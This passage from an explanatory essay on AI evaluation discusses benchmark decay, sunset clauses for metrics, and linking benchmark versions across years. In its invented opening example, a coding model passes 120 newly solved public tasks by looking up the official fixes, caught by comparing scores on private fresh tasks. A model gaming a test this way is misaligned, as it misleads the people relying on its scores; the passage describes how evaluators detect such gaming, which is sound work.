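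A company could monitor a coding model in the same way. In this invented example, the public benchmark has 500 tasks, and an independent tester writes 400 new private tasks each quarter. The tester also runs an older, unchanging model on the new tasks.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, public benchmark | 62% | 70% | 79% | 88% |
| Current model, fresh tasks | 55% | 56% | 55% | 56% |
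| Older model, fresh tasks | 48% | 49% | 48% | 48% |

The public score has risen by 26 points and the fresh score by one. Chance can't explain the difference, because a score of 55% on 400 tasks has a margin of error of about 5 points. The fresh tasks haven't become harder either, because the older model's score on them hasn't fallen. The public gains probably don't carry over to new work.

This could still be honest specialisation, so the tester reads the logs for the 130 public tasks that the model newly passes. In 120 of them, the model looked up the official fix, which is gaming. The tester knew where to look because the two rows diverged. A company that published only the average of the two scores would have reported steady progress, from 58.5% to 72%.

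The check works only while the developer can't train for the fresh tasks. Monitoring can fail for similar reasons. If a company's incident count affects its reputation, it can lower the count by making incidents harder to report. Gasser and colleagues therefore think monitoring itself may decay.

### Expiry dates

Gasser and colleagues propose that every major evaluation framework include a *sunset clause*, under which a benchmark expires after a set time unless someone shows that it still works. Independent reviewers would regularly check whether each metric still tracks the ability, risk or behaviour it was meant to measure. This counters gradual decay, and it also counters surrogation by making people ask what the number stands for.

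Gasser and colleagues list several warning signs: scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, evidence of contamination, and benchmark gains without matching real-world improvements. Only the last two point clearly to a bad metric. Scores can also approach the maximum because models have become good at the task, as probably happened on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. When a metric does fail, Gasser and colleagues want reviewers to find out why people thought it was adequate, and only then replace it.

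They go too far in calling decay inevitable, since the ranking of image models held up after ten years of tuning to ImageNet. But their proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because a metric that still works can pass its review and stay in use. The review is the harder problem, because reviewers can only check a metric against its construct if they have better evidence about the construct, such as maintainers' opinions of code or patients' accounts of their waits. People use metrics because that evidence is hard to collect. Collecting it for a review every year or two takes less work than collecting it for every model, which is the best argument for fixed dates. Manheim also recommends a fixed date, along with triggers for an earlier review.

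### Losing the trend

Replacing metrics often makes it hard to tell whether anything has improved. Artificial Analysis has published three named versions of its index of AI models since 2024 and recalculated the scale at least five more times without changing the name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the same models' scores before and after such changes and found median ratios of new to old scores between 0.56 and 0.88. A typical model with a score of 50 would have dropped to between 28 and 44, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

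A simple conversion factor may not fix this. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared two versions of METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long people need) that a model completes half the time. For the seven models with scores on both versions,

log₂(new horizon) = constant + 1.206 × log₂(old horizon)

A doubling on the old version thus corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and five doublings (a 32-fold increase) correspond to a 65-fold increase. Someone who joined the two series with a fixed conversion factor would see progress speed up at the join even if its pace had not changed. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only seven models, and the true figure could be as low as 1.02, which would make the problem negligible.

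Evaluators usually connect two versions of a benchmark by running some of the same models on both. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) advises benchmark maintainers to do this when continuity matters and otherwise to treat the versions as separate scales. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple conversion would take between 23 and 31 shared models. One large comparison that *GardenBench* cites cost $40,000 for nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $500 per model-benchmark pair. At that price, running 30 models on two versions would cost about $30,000, which a large evaluator could afford.

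Statistical models can also link benchmarks that share only some of their models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale, so that they can compare models that never took the same test. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses a formula of this kind:

score = α + λ × capability + error

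Each benchmark has its own α, for how easy it is, and its own λ, for how strongly its scores respond to capability. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o has results on 17 tests that Artificial Analysis used at various times between 2024 and 2026, so it helps connect the earlier tests to the later ones.

The benchmarks used as links can decay too. If answers to an old benchmark leak, newer models will score higher on it than equally capable older ones, and the formula will count the difference as progress. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) checked its linking benchmarks for this kind of drift between models from different years and flagged six of the nine it could test. Evaluators who want a long record therefore need to keep some of the linking questions private as well, and replace them a few at a time.
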